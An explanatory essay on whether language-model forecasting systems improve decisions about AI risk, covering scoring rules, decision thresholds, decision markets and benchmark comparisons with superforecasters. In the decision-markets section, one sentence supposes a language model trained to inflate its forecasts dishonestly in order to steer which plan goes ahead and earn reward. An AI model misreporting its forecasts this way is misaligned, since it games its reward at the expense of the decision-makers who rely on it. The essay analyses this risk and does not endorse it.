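# Machine learning forecasting tools and the quality of decisions about AI risk

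## What automated forecasting is and why it was proposed as a safety tool

Automated forecasting is the use of machine learning to estimate the probability of future events without a person making each judgment. For example, an automated forecaster might estimate the probability that a ceasefire will hold until June, or that an AI company will release a certain model before the end of the year. Most current forecasters of this kind run on language models, the technology behind chatbots, and search the news before they answer. They imitate judgmental forecasting, in which people combine news, past cases and general knowledge to estimate the chance of something that may never have happened before. The other main tradition, statistical forecasting, fits a mathematical model to a long series of past numbers, which is seldom available for wars, elections and new technologies.

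The idea that such systems could make AI safer dates from 2021, when *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues) proposed forecasting tools to help political leaders and military command centers avoid disastrous mistakes. The proposal is unusual because it tries to improve the judgment of the people in charge of a dangerous AI system rather than change the system itself.

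### Questions and scores

Nobody can check a forecast of a vague event, so forecasters work on questions with precise terms. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) assembled a collection of questions for *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*. One was whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would achieve liftoff before May 1, 2023. The answer would be Yes if the rocket left the launchpad intact and under its own power before 11:59pm Eastern time on April 30. The question opened on April 17 and resolved Yes on April 20. Resolution, which means settling a question once people know the outcome, sometimes goes wrong. Metaculus, a large public forecasting site, annuls roughly 8% of its questions for ambiguity or other faults, according to FutureSearch, a company that generates forecasting questions automatically.

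Sites like Metaculus run tournaments on these questions and combine the participants' answers into a crowd forecast, which is usually more accurate than most of the individual answers. People with a record of unusually accurate tournament forecasts are called superforecasters. In prediction markets, traders instead buy and sell contracts that pay, for example, one dollar if the event happens, so a price of 30 cents is read as a 30% chance.

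Calibration and the Brier score are two measures of how good forecasts are. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of events. If a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, it rains on 70% of the days for which they gave a 70% chance of rain. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Averaged over many questions, it ranges from 0 (perfect) to 1.

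| Forecast of rain | Brier score over the ten days |
|---|---|
| 100% every day | 0.30 |
| 50% every day | 0.25 |
| 70% every day | 0.21 |
| 90% on the seven wet days, 10% on the three dry ones | 0.01 |

The forecaster who gives 70% every day is perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The forecaster in the last row is slightly underconfident but scores far better, because those forecasts separate the wet days from the dry. Giving 100% every day scores worse than giving 50%. The Brier score is strictly proper, which means that a forecaster who thinks the chance of rain is 70% gets the best expected score by giving exactly 70%.

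### From question to probability

The system that Halawi and colleagues built at the University of California, Berkeley is the easiest to follow, and later systems keep much of its design. Given a question about who will win an election, a language model splits it into sub-questions, such as ones about campaign money or the economy, and turns each into a search query for a news archive. Without this step, the model searched directly for polls. Another model grades each article for relevance from its title and first 250 words. The system drops the low-scoring articles, summarizes the rest, and passes on the fifteen most relevant summaries.

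At the next stage, the model follows a series of steps set out in its prompt, the written instructions it receives. It rephrases the question, adds background, and writes out reasons why the event may or may not happen. It weighs these reasons and gives a first probability. Then it checks that number for over- or underconfidence and against base rates, meaning how often similar events have happened.

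Because a single run gives an unstable forecast, the system makes six. Three come from the language model GPT-4 under different prompts, and three come from a version of GPT-4 with extra training in forecasting. The system then combines them using a trimmed mean, an average that gives outliers less weight.

Newer systems give the model more freedom in how it searches. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the investment firm Bridgewater in which several agents work separately, each choosing its next search based on the results of the last. A supervisor model looks for points where the agents disagree and runs further searches to settle them. Finally, a statistical correction moves the probabilities away from 50%, because language models give answers that are too close to it. For example, a model may answer 60% when the true chance is 85%. Zhang and Stadie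 (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, rebuilt this system with ten agents. They also rebuilt a simpler system from Elon Musk's company xAI, which averages eight independent forecasts and has no supervisor.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) includes the record of a single run, which shows how a model's probability estimate changes as it searches for evidence. President Trump had ordered the Gulf of Mexico renamed, and the question was whether the reference site WorldAtlas.com would display "Gulf of America" before July 1, 2025. The estimate started at 0.50 and fell to 0.05 after a first search showed that attempts to rename places had a poor record. It rose to 0.65 after the model found the executive order and the news that Google Maps had changed its label, then stayed there through seven steps of inconclusive searching. The model finally submitted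 0.28, based partly on the fact that WorldAtlas uses static map images that someone has to edit by hand.

The site did not change in time. Four of the five parallel runs had missed the point about static maps, and the average of all five forecasts was 0.57. That gives a Brier score of 0.32, worse than the 0.08 for the one run that had caught it. Averaging still did better across Murphy's full set of 400 questions, because nobody knows beforehand which run will be the good one. It is less clear whether a supervisor improves on a plain average. Alur and colleagues found that a supervisor that only reads and weighs the forecasts does worse than the average, because it gives outliers too much weight, and that a supervisor is worth having because of the extra searches it runs. Murphy tried a similar supervisor, with searches, and the plain average still did better in preliminary tests.

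Combining several forecasts is close to standard among people who build these systems for competition. In a fall 2025 Metaculus tournament, 86% of the prize winners who answered a survey did so, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's own analyses. Among the top fifteen, 40% explicitly calculated base rates, against 7% of the bottom half of the winners. These correlations come from a few dozen entrants and may partly reflect who was trying hardest. For each question, winners averaged about 28 calls to a language model, and the top fifteen spent about $1.40. Human forecasting skill is scarce, and no panel of experts covers thousands of questions at that price.

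### Autocast and the datasets that followed

A forecasting dataset is a collection of questions about events, with dates and outcomes, that researchers use to train or test automated forecasters. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) describes an early one, Autocast, which contains 6,707 questions from three public tournaments. Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt, who both contributed to the 2021 proposal, helped to build it. Some questions had yes-or-no answers, such as whether a Tesla would demonstrate full autonomy before the end of 2021 (the answer was no). Others asked for a number, a date or a choice from a list. About half had not yet resolved, and for those the crowd's forecast could be used in place of the answer during training.

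The questions came with more than 200 gigabytes of news from 2016 to mid-2022, sorted by publication date. The sorting lets researchers run a backtest, in which they ask about something that has already happened and show the forecaster only news published beforehand. A model can practice this way if the text it learned from also ends before the event, but people cannot, because anyone asked to judge the odds of a Soviet collapse from the viewpoint of 1980 already knows the outcome.

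Backtests often suffer from leakage, in which information about the outcome reaches the forecaster and can make a poor system look accurate. Alur and colleagues give the example of a question on whether Alphabet's share price would reach $190 by December 2024. A search for "Google stock price analysis" may return an article that reports the answer, even with a date filter on, because websites update old pages and search engines misdate them.

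On Autocast's true/false questions, the best model was right 65% of the time, compared with 92% for the human crowd and 50% for random guessing. The crowd's figure is based on its last forecast before each question closed, when much was already known, but the models could also use news published up to that point.

Forecasting systems have improved since then. In 2024 the system by Halawi and colleagues was right on 71.5% of a newer and harder set of questions, against 77.0% for the crowd. Its Brier score was 0.179, against the crowd's 0.149. Part of the gain came from training on past questions. The researchers had models write tens of thousands of forecasts with reasoning, kept those that beat the crowd without differing greatly from it, and trained GPT-4 on a sample. By July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on one standard test, according to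 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, although the human forecasts used for comparison date from 2024.

Autocast used questions that tournament organizers had written by hand. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes a workflow that finds events in data releases, news and prediction markets, writes questions about them, and resolves those questions automatically. The forecaster can search an archive and the live web, with results limited by date.

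### The safety argument

Hendrycks and colleagues divided safety research into four problems. Three concern the AI system itself: making it withstand unusual or hostile conditions, monitoring it for hazards, and giving it the right goals. The fourth, systemic safety, concerns the system's surroundings and includes improving decision-making, which they described in 2021 as a "speculative approach".

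They argued that a reliable AI system is still dangerous if the institution steering it makes bad decisions. They compared this to nuclear weapons, which were dependable technology, yet misunderstanding and political turbulence led to several close calls during the Cold War. They added that the most pivotal decisions are made during crises, and that future crises may be as risky as those were if states keep turning machine learning into weapons. Leaders would therefore need tools for uncertain, fast-moving situations.

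The comparison shows that reliable hardware does not protect anyone from a bad decision. It does not show that probabilities would have improved Cold War decisions, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not explain how a forecast would have changed the course of any particular crisis. The forecasts they describe cover the next few months or years, while a nuclear crisis can begin and end within two weeks, so forecasts may help leaders avoid a crisis more than they help them manage one.

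A second proposed tool, which gets less attention, is an advisory system that would bring up "crucial considerations", the factors and questions that decision-makers have overlooked. A forecasting tool only improves the estimate of a risk that somebody has already thought to ask about. The advisory system could point to similar past cases, identify who has a stake in the decision, suggest options and explain the trade-offs. It looks like the more useful of the two for a leader in the middle of a crisis. It is also much harder to test, because an overlooked consideration has no resolution date and can't be given a Brier score.

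Hendrycks and colleagues warned that people might rely too much on an accurate forecasting tool, and that careless presentation of its output might encourage them to take risks. For the first warning, they cite a paper on risk compensation, the tendency of people to behave less carefully when they feel protected. A leader who hears that escalation is only 5% likely may take a gamble they would have avoided without the forecast.

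A year later the advocates were, if anything, more guarded. In a 2022 post for readers worried about existential risk, Hendrycks and a co-author called the area "tentative". Their main reservation was that work on forecasting might also raise the general abilities of AI systems, a side effect known as a capabilities externality. They rated the area's importance two out of three and wrote that it "would not solve any fundamental problems in AI safety on its own". They also listed objections, without endorsing all of them. One was the risk writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb's argument that relying on forecasts gives people a false sense of security and leaves them more exposed to rare, extreme events. Another was that a fair test of forecasts for such events would need decades of historical data.

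The post also illustrated the mechanism with two examples. The first was the Cuban Missile Crisis, as the kind of moment when leaders decide on gut feeling. The second, closer to the AI industry, was a hasty deployment by a developer that wrongly believes a rival is further ahead.

A forecasting tool can prevent that deployment only if three conditions hold. It must accurately forecast the rival's progress, and such a forecast is much harder to verify than one of next month's interest rate. The developer's leaders must act on the forecast, whatever their staff and investors tell them. Their action must also lower the risk. A three-month delay, for example, does little if the engineers spend it making the model more powerful instead of testing its safety. The claim that automated forecasters would make AI safer depends on all three conditions, but a high benchmark score is evidence only of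 accuracy.

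## When a more accurate forecast leads to a better decision

Suppose an AI developer can release a new model now or delay it for more safety work. The delay causes a loss of 10 on the developer's combined scale for money, reputation and injury to other people. If the model would otherwise cause a serious accident, the delay prevents a loss of 200. Delaying makes sense when the expected loss from an accident, which is 200 times its probability, is more than 10. The probability must therefore be above 10/200, or 5%.

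This 5% is the developer's decision threshold, the probability above which it would choose a different action. The rule for setting the threshold comes from weather forecasting. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* describes someone who can either pay a cost C to protect against bad weather or risk a loss L. They should pay for protection whenever the probability of bad weather is above C/L. The few estimates of C/L for real businesses are low: 3% for drying raisins, 2–5% for orchards, 1–12% for loading fuel onto aircraft and 12.5% for gritting roads in winter.

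### A worked example

Suppose 4% of releases like this one cause an accident. That is below the threshold, so without a forecast the developer always releases, and its expected loss is 8 (4% of 200). Now suppose a forecaster correctly sorts the releases into two groups, a fifth of them with a 12% risk and the rest with a 2% risk. The developer will delay the riskier group, losing 10 on each release instead of an average of 24. It will release the others and lose 4 on average. Its expected loss falls to (0.2 × 10) + (0.8 × 4) = 5.2.

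The saving of 2.8 is the value of information, the expected gain from choosing after seeing the forecast instead of before. A perfect forecaster would reduce the loss to 0.4, the loss from delaying only the 4% of releases that would go wrong. This forecaster therefore achieves 37% of the possible saving, although its Brier score is only 4% better than that of someone who gives every release a 4% chance of going wrong (0.0368 against 0.0384).

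A much larger gain in accuracy can leave the decision unchanged. Suppose the developer moves on to a more dangerous kind of model, and half of the releases would cause an accident. A forecaster that gives 50% every time has a Brier score of 0.25. One that correctly gives 20% to half of the releases and 80% to the other half scores 0.16. With either forecaster, the developer delays every release at a cost of 10, because even 20% is well above the 5% threshold.

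A forecast that leaves a decision unchanged can also have been worth paying for, because nobody knew beforehand what the forecast would be. *Getting it Righter, Faster* (2017), a report by the think tank CNAS, describes a trial at the US State Department's anti-narcotics bureau. The bureau had to decide how much to spend on destroying Colombian coca crops by hand, which depended on whether Colombia would start spraying them from the air again. Superforecasters thought spraying was unlikely to resume before August 2018. The bureau thought so too, so the forecasts had little effect. But the official in charge said that a high probability of spraying would probably have led the bureau to spend less on manual work or favor shorter programs.

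### Comparing two forecasters

A rational agent acting alone can't expect to do worse by looking at free information, because it can always ignore it and do what it would have done anyway. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof of this in 1967. In the early 1950s, another statistician, David Blackwell, worked out when one source of information is better than another for everybody. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that "better" here means every decision-maker can expect to do at least as well with that source, whatever they are deciding.

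That test is demanding, and in many pairs neither forecaster passes it against the other. The table also includes a forecaster that gives fewer but stronger warnings about the same releases.

| Forecaster | Probability of an accident | Brier score | Developer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 4% for every release | 0.0384 | 8.0 |
| Broad warnings | 12% for one release in five, 2% for the rest | 0.0368 | 5.2 |
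| Narrow warnings | 60% for one release in fifty, 2.9% for the rest | 0.0320 | 5.8 |
| Perfect | 100% before every accident, otherwise 0% | 0 | 0.4 |

All four are perfectly calibrated. The narrow warnings have a better Brier score than the broad ones, but they cover only 30% of the accidents, while the broad ones cover 60%, so this developer loses more by relying on the narrow ones. A developer with a threshold of 30% would prefer the narrow warnings, since it would never act on a risk of 12%.

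A real language model can also be less accurate than another but more useful for some decisions. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) compares four models' forecasts of the probability of rain. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had a better Brier score than Alibaba's Qwen-Plus (0.232 against 0.252), but Qwen was more useful for people with thresholds below about 50%, and its advantage was greatest at 23%. The result shows that such reversals occur, but because the models are small or old and the forecasts cover only the weather, it doesn't show how common reversals are among the best forecasters.

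Feng and colleagues think that in most pairs of forecasters, one is close enough to being better for everyone. They rescaled all decisions so that, whichever action a person takes, the good and bad outcomes differ in value by at most 1. When they ignored disadvantages of up to 0.05 on this scale, they could rank more than 80% of the pairs. But 0.05 is a lot to ignore in decisions about rare disasters. The entire benefit of the broad warnings in the table is less than 0.03 on the same scale.

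They also found that some common methods of correcting a model's calibration can make its forecasts less useful. After one of these, temperature scaling, someone using the forecasts could lose more than 0.05 in nearly half of the tests. This matters to developers of automated forecasters because Bridgewater's correction, which moves probabilities away from 50%, makes small probabilities smaller. If a model correctly forecasts a 6% risk and the correction lowers it to 3%, an AI developer that delays releases when the risk exceeds 5% will go ahead with a release it should have delayed.

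### What an average score hides

The Brier score is a poor guide for this developer because it gives every threshold the same weight. Richardson explains this using the Brier skill score, the percentage improvement over always forecasting the base rate. It equals the share of possible savings that the forecast would achieve across users whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. In the worked example, the broad warnings help only users with thresholds between 2% and 12%. Users with other thresholds would act the same way for both groups of releases, so the skill score is 4%, although the developer gets 37% of the possible savings.

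The same gap appears in real weather forecasts. Richardson studied the European weather center's five-day forecasts of heavy rain, which had a base rate of 2%. Their Brier skill score was 0.06, which looks close to useless, but the users who benefited most got about 60% of the benefit they would have got from perfect forecasts. The choice of measure also affects how forecasters build their systems. Weather centers get probabilities by running many simulations, and running more than 30 to 50 does little to improve the Brier score. Several hundred may be worthwhile for rare events and users who act at low probabilities.

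Other scores put more weight on low thresholds. One is the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. By the formula in *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), it gives a threshold of 5% about five times the weight of a threshold of 50%, and a threshold of 1% about 25 times. *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) goes further, with a measure that concentrates on the range where the decision-maker acts. One could also score forecasts at a single threshold, but *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that such a score can't distinguish between forecasts on the same side of that threshold. With a threshold of 5%, a forecast of 99% would get the same score as a forecast of 6%.

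The mix of questions in a test also affects how forecasters rank. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical test with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster that predicts the rare events perfectly but gives every coin flip a 50% chance gets a Brier score of 0.125, where lower is better. A forecaster that gives every rare event a 5% chance but improves its score on the coin flips from 0.25 to 0.15 gets about 0.1, and so ranks higher. The first forecaster is more useful to someone worried about disasters, despite its worse score.

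For AI risk, a moderately accurate forecaster used on the right releases may do more good than an excellent one used on elections and share prices. But its accuracy would be hard to establish. A hundred releases would lead to two accidents on average if each had a 2% risk of one, and five if each had a 5% risk, but either number could easily occur by chance in either case.

### Where the guarantee fails

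People can ignore a bad forecast only if they know it is bad. Suppose the true risk is 6% for every release, and the developer rightly delays them all, losing 10 on each. A worthless forecaster then gives a risk of 3% for half of them, chosen at random. If the developer believes these forecasts, it goes ahead with those releases and loses an average of 12 on each instead of 10.

*Value of Partial Information* (Eichberger and Pasichnichenko, 2025) studies people who don't know how reliable their information is. Blackwell's result assumes that people know this and maximize expected utility. Without those assumptions, information can have a negative value for someone who dislikes unknown odds. The paper cites an experiment in which most participants with this aversion valued information negatively. Leaders who receive forecasts about unprecedented AI accidents will be in a similar position,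 because they will have little record by which to judge the forecaster. Blackwell's result also doesn't cover a developer whose rivals react to what it learns, or one that leaves other people to bear the harm.

The developer also needs an estimate of the harm to know its threshold. With a delay cost of 10, the broad warnings in the table are useful only if an accident would cost between about 83 and 500. Below that range the developer should release whether or not there is a warning, and above it the developer should always delay. Two people who put the harm at 50 and at 5,000 could therefore disagree about every release even if they agreed on every probability. The State Department bureau had a milder form of this problem. CNAS reports that the bureau couldn't easily put numbers on the political and reputational effects of its options, so the precise forecasts did not lead to a precise comparison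 of those options.

Even when the forecast and the threshold are both right, the better decision may be the riskier one. Suppose an accident causes a loss of 400, which lowers the threshold to 2.5%. With a base rate of 4%, the developer delays everything and has no accidents. With the broad warnings, it can release the 2% group, and its expected loss falls from 10 to 8.4. But it now has an accident in 1.6% of cases. The forecasts have improved its decisions by its own standards, but only by avoiding delays. A forecaster's effect on safety therefore depends on what people would do without it, and it helps most where they are taking risks they would refuse if they understood them.

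### Choosing between policies

If a delay prevents only half of the accidents, rather than all of them as assumed so far, the harm averted is 100 and the threshold rises to 10%. The developer will still delay the releases with a 12% risk, but each delay now saves 2 on average instead of 14. The value of the forecast therefore drops from 2.8 to 0.4.

The developer therefore needs two conditional forecasts, one of the probability of an accident if it releases now and one of the probability if it delays. In *Forecasting in Policymaking*, Spokojny (2022) suggests using conditional forecasts in foreign policy. Officials would propose, for example, three interventions, and forecasters would estimate each one's chance of success and compare it with doing nothing. Officials would also have to define success, which Spokojny thinks would be a major improvement by itself. But Spokojny acknowledges that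 nobody had rigorously studied whether conditional forecasts improve policy.

Forecasts of what each option would lead to are hard to study, partly because nobody observes the outcome of the option not chosen. If a developer delays a release, for example, the forecast for releasing can't be scored. This also gives forecasters a reason to be dishonest when their forecasts determine the choice. Economists call such an arrangement a decision market, a term that *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) credits to Robin Hanson.

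Suppose a company will adopt whichever of two safety plans has the higher forecast chance of success. The forecast for plan A is 80%, which is correct. The forecast for plan B is 50%, but one trader knows that its real chance is 75%. If the market rewards traders for improving the Brier score, this trader earns nothing by correcting plan B to 75%, because the company will still choose plan A and cancel the bets on plan B. If the trader instead claims 85%, the company chooses plan B, the worse plan, and the trader can expect a reward because 85% is still closer to 75% than 50% is. Training could teach a language model to inflate forecasts in the same way if its forecasts decided which plan went ahead and its reward came only from the questions that resolved.

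*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes a solution in which the decision-maker chooses partly at random, so that every option has some chance of going ahead, and adjusts the rewards to match. The decision-maker must then sometimes pick an option that looks worse. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes that making those chances very small causes the rewards to vary wildly and makes the decision-maker's worst possible loss large. A company might accept a partly random choice between two advertisements, but a government probably would not let chance decide whether to release a dangerous model.

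Honest conditional forecasts can mislead too, because a policy can be correlated with an outcome without causing it. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, a post about governing by conditional markets, gives the example of vitamin D. People with high levels of it are much less likely to die, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. A market on whether a random person will die should therefore give a lower probability if that person has high vitamin D, even if every trader thinks taking the vitamin does nothing.

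The same thing could easily happen with AI releases. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, with a 30% risk of an accident if the developer releases it now and 15% if it delays. For the others, the risks are 2% and 1%. The developer uses internal tests to identify the dangerous models and delays only those. An outside forecaster who hasn't seen the tests will correctly give a 15% chance of an accident if there is a delay and 2% if there isn't. A minister who took these numbers to show the effect of delaying would conclude that delays make accidents over seven times more likely, when a delay actually halves the risk for every model. The problem goes away if the forecaster has seen everything the developer will base its choice on. This is an argument for running forecasting tools inside companies, with access to test results, instead of relying on public markets.

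### Warnings that prevent what they predict

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) deals with forecasts that change their own outcome. For example, a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases may lead a government to introduce social distancing, which keeps cases from rising. In some situations, no single number can be correct. Suppose a release carries a 12% risk of an accident, a delay would prevent any accident, and the developer delays if the forecast risk is above 5%. A forecast above 5% then leads to a delay, which makes the true probability zero, while a forecast below 5% leads to a release, which makes it 12%.

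A forecaster whose warnings work will therefore look like one that raises false alarms. In the worked example, the developer delays every release with a 12% forecast and none of them causes an accident, so the record shows that events forecast at 12% never happened. The broad warnings get a Brier score of 0.0186. A forecaster who gave 4% every time, warning nobody, would have scored 0.0163 on the same events, which is better because lower scores are more accurate. A company that chose its forecaster by this record would replace the one whose warnings had prevented the accidents. If it used the record as training data, it would train the next model to rate the most dangerous releases as safe.

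Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that a prediction market's price can become a common reference point that people use to coordinate, whether or not the price is accurate.

A conditional forecast such as "12% if you release, 0% if you delay" avoids the contradiction because it is correct whatever the developer does. But if the developer delays because of the 12% forecast, only the 0% forecast can be checked against the outcome. Tournament forecasts mostly avoid this problem, probably because few of the people who could change the outcome act on them.

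## How accurate automated forecasters are in live tests

In a live test, forecasters answer questions about events that have not happened yet, and the organizers score them once the outcomes are known. This takes months, but the answers cannot leak because nobody knows them yet. Two live tests compare automated forecasters with very good human ones: ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, and FutureEval, run by Metaculus. In both, the best automated forecasters clearly trailed the best people in 2025. By the end of 2026, neither test showed a statistically reliable difference between them.

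### ForecastBench

ForecastBench releases a new round of 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes from templates using databases of armed conflict, economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia pages. A typical one is whether conflict in a certain region will increase by a certain date. The other half are market questions, which come from Polymarket, Metaculus and two similar sites. One was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

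The institute puts more weight on the market questions as a test of judgment. Answering a dataset question is mostly a matter of looking up many numbers and working out a base rate, which language models do well, while a market question is often about a one-off event.

The human forecasts come from 39 superforecasters who answered one round of questions in July 2024. Today's systems answer different questions, so the institute has to adjust everyone's Brier scores for difficulty. For market questions, it subtracts the Brier score of the market's price on the day the forecasts were due from the forecaster's score (Dominus 2026, *The Copier Line*). On the 57 market questions from 2024 that have resolved, the superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market 0.100, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.017. A negative score means that they beat the market.

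In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41. Roughly, if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. Two systems from xAI and one from Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. Researchers usually claim a difference only when the p-value is below 0.05. But a high p-value doesn't prove equal accuracy, because a test with too few questions can miss a real difference, and the gaps for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems could well be real.

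Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no named system had done before. On dataset questions, AI systems had already caught up in May, and 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard by July. This progress was fast. As recently as October 2025, the best model on the benchmark had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with the superforecasters' 0.081, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. The institute's trend line projected parity in November 2026.

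The weakest part of the comparison is the age of the human forecasts. The institute warns that the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. It promised a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026 but had not published any results by early December. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), published on November 19 after conversations with people at the institute, still relied on the July announcement.

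### FutureEval

Metaculus collects new human forecasts each time it compares bots with people. Its human team is ten professional forecasters, called Pros, whom it chooses for their track record on the site and for explaining their reasoning clearly. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the round that ran from January to April 2026. That round had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by March 15. The Pros answered 99 of the questions.

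The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other. The bots had the last hour and a half of that period, and Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. Metaculus formed a bot team from the ten bots that had done best on the questions the Pros didn't answer. Choosing the ten best on the shared questions would have favored bots that had been lucky on those questions. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

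The head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the Pros' probability. If the Pros gave the outcome 70% and the bots gave it 57%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.57/0.70), or about −20. The bots averaged about −20 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026, which is roughly the score for giving 69% when the Pros gave 70%.

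| Round | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6, calculated from the p-value |

The newest row comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which Metaculus published on December 1. The Pros won again, but their lead (p = 0.935) and the small improvement since spring are both almost meaningless. The notable change is the bots' jump between mid-2025 and early 2026, after four rounds of no visible progress against the Pros.

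Better language models probably explain part of the jump. The ten highest-placed outside bot makers who answered a survey had all used GPT-5.2 or a later OpenAI model. The software around the models also seems to matter more than it did. In mid-2025 one of Metaculus's own simple bots, which runs a single prompt several times after a news search, came second out of 96, but in spring 2026 the best such bot came 18th out of 173. Expensive research teams had no great advantage, since seven of the top ten bot makers were hobbyists.

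A bot team's score overstates how accurate its individual bots are. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.5 against the Pro team, and nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. In summer, four of the ten Pros did. Adding more bots doesn't always help either, since a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12. A government should therefore expect somewhat worse forecasts than the headline score suggests if it buys a single system, and much worse forecasts if it averages every available system.

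Metaculus also runs the Metaculus Cup, in which people and bots compete directly on about fifty questions. A bot from the forecasting company Preseen came third in spring 2026. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in the summer cup on August 20. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. With only about fifty questions, though, luck can affect the rankings a lot. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* judged the best bots and the best people too close to tell apart, but guessed that the bots were slightly better in finance and the people slightly better at everything else.

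### Why the two tests seemed to disagree

In the summer of 2026, one could cite ForecastBench as evidence that automated forecasters matched humans, or Metaculus as evidence that humans were far ahead. Much of the disagreement was due to timing, because the Metaculus results available then ended in mid-2025 and the spring 2026 results did not come out until September.

The designs also differ in ways that push the results in different directions. ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions, half of them from databases. People at Metaculus write or select the questions for FutureEval, and nearly half of those ask for a number or a choice from a list. In spring, the bots beat the Pros on numerical questions (3.5) but lost on yes-or-no (−2.5) and multiple-choice questions (−5.0). There were only nine multiple-choice questions, and Metaculus advises against reading much into the differences between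 question types.

The two benchmarks also use different human forecasters. ForecastBench uses superforecasters who forecast once, in 2024, and mostly worked alone. FutureEval uses current professionals who can confer and may use language models in their research. This makes FutureEval harder for the bots, but it also means the professionals' scores don't measure what people can do without AI.

ForecastBench favors the humans in one respect. It compares a single AI system with the median of a crowd, as a reader points out in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. FutureEval compares a team with a team. For example, Cassi's bot did worse in the spring FutureEval round than the July announcement alone would suggest, finishing behind all ten Pros on the questions they also answered. However, its margin of error overlapped with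 theirs, and the version that drew level with the superforecasters on ForecastBench may have been a later one.

### The dispute over parity

The best-known critic of the July announcement is Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has money at stake. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the institute compared constantly improving machines with "a frozen human baseline". It adds that superforecasters normally discuss questions and update their answers, and that randomized trials found teams more accurate than individuals. It also criticizes the questions, saying that anyone can settle the one about Messi and Ronaldo from a sports database and that it is nothing like the questions about emerging risks that the company's clients bring.

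Many superforecasters had similar doubts before the result came in. In a February 2026 survey by the institute, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes some of their reasons, including one forecaster's view that with so many systems tested so often, one would eventually pass by chance. Chance could explain any one system's success, but it is a less persuasive explanation when systems from three companies reach the baseline at about the same time.

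FutureEval is the best available answer to the complaint about the baseline. Its Pros were current, had three days to forecast and could talk to each other, and the bots came within about a point of them. *Not So Fast* praises Metaculus for keeping its human benchmark up to date and cites its finding that Pros led "by a large margin". That large margin disappeared in the two later rounds. These rounds don't address the complaint about the questions, however. Good Judgment also reports that language models have not matched superforecasters in its client work, though it acknowledges that the sample is small.

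The age of the baseline could also put automated systems at a disadvantage. The institute scores market questions relative to the market. If markets have become more accurate since 2024, partly because bots now trade on them, a system has to be better today to beat them by as much as the superforecasters did then. Nobody will know the direction of the bias until a new group of superforecasters answers the same questions as the current systems.

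The published scores are easy to misread because they can change without any new forecasts. ForecastBench now uses a scale called the Brier Index, on which always answering 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that in April 2026 the superforecasters led the nearest AI by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions. By August they trailed Cassi by 75.6 to 76.6, although they had made no new forecasts. Their score fell because newer questions were harder for the market, and ForecastBench uses the market's average error to convert everyone's scores to the index.

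### Can the systems beat a market price?

Everyone who answers a market question on ForecastBench, human or machine, can see the market's price from ten days before the forecasts were due, so a high score may come from copying. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. People used the prices too. One superforecaster wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

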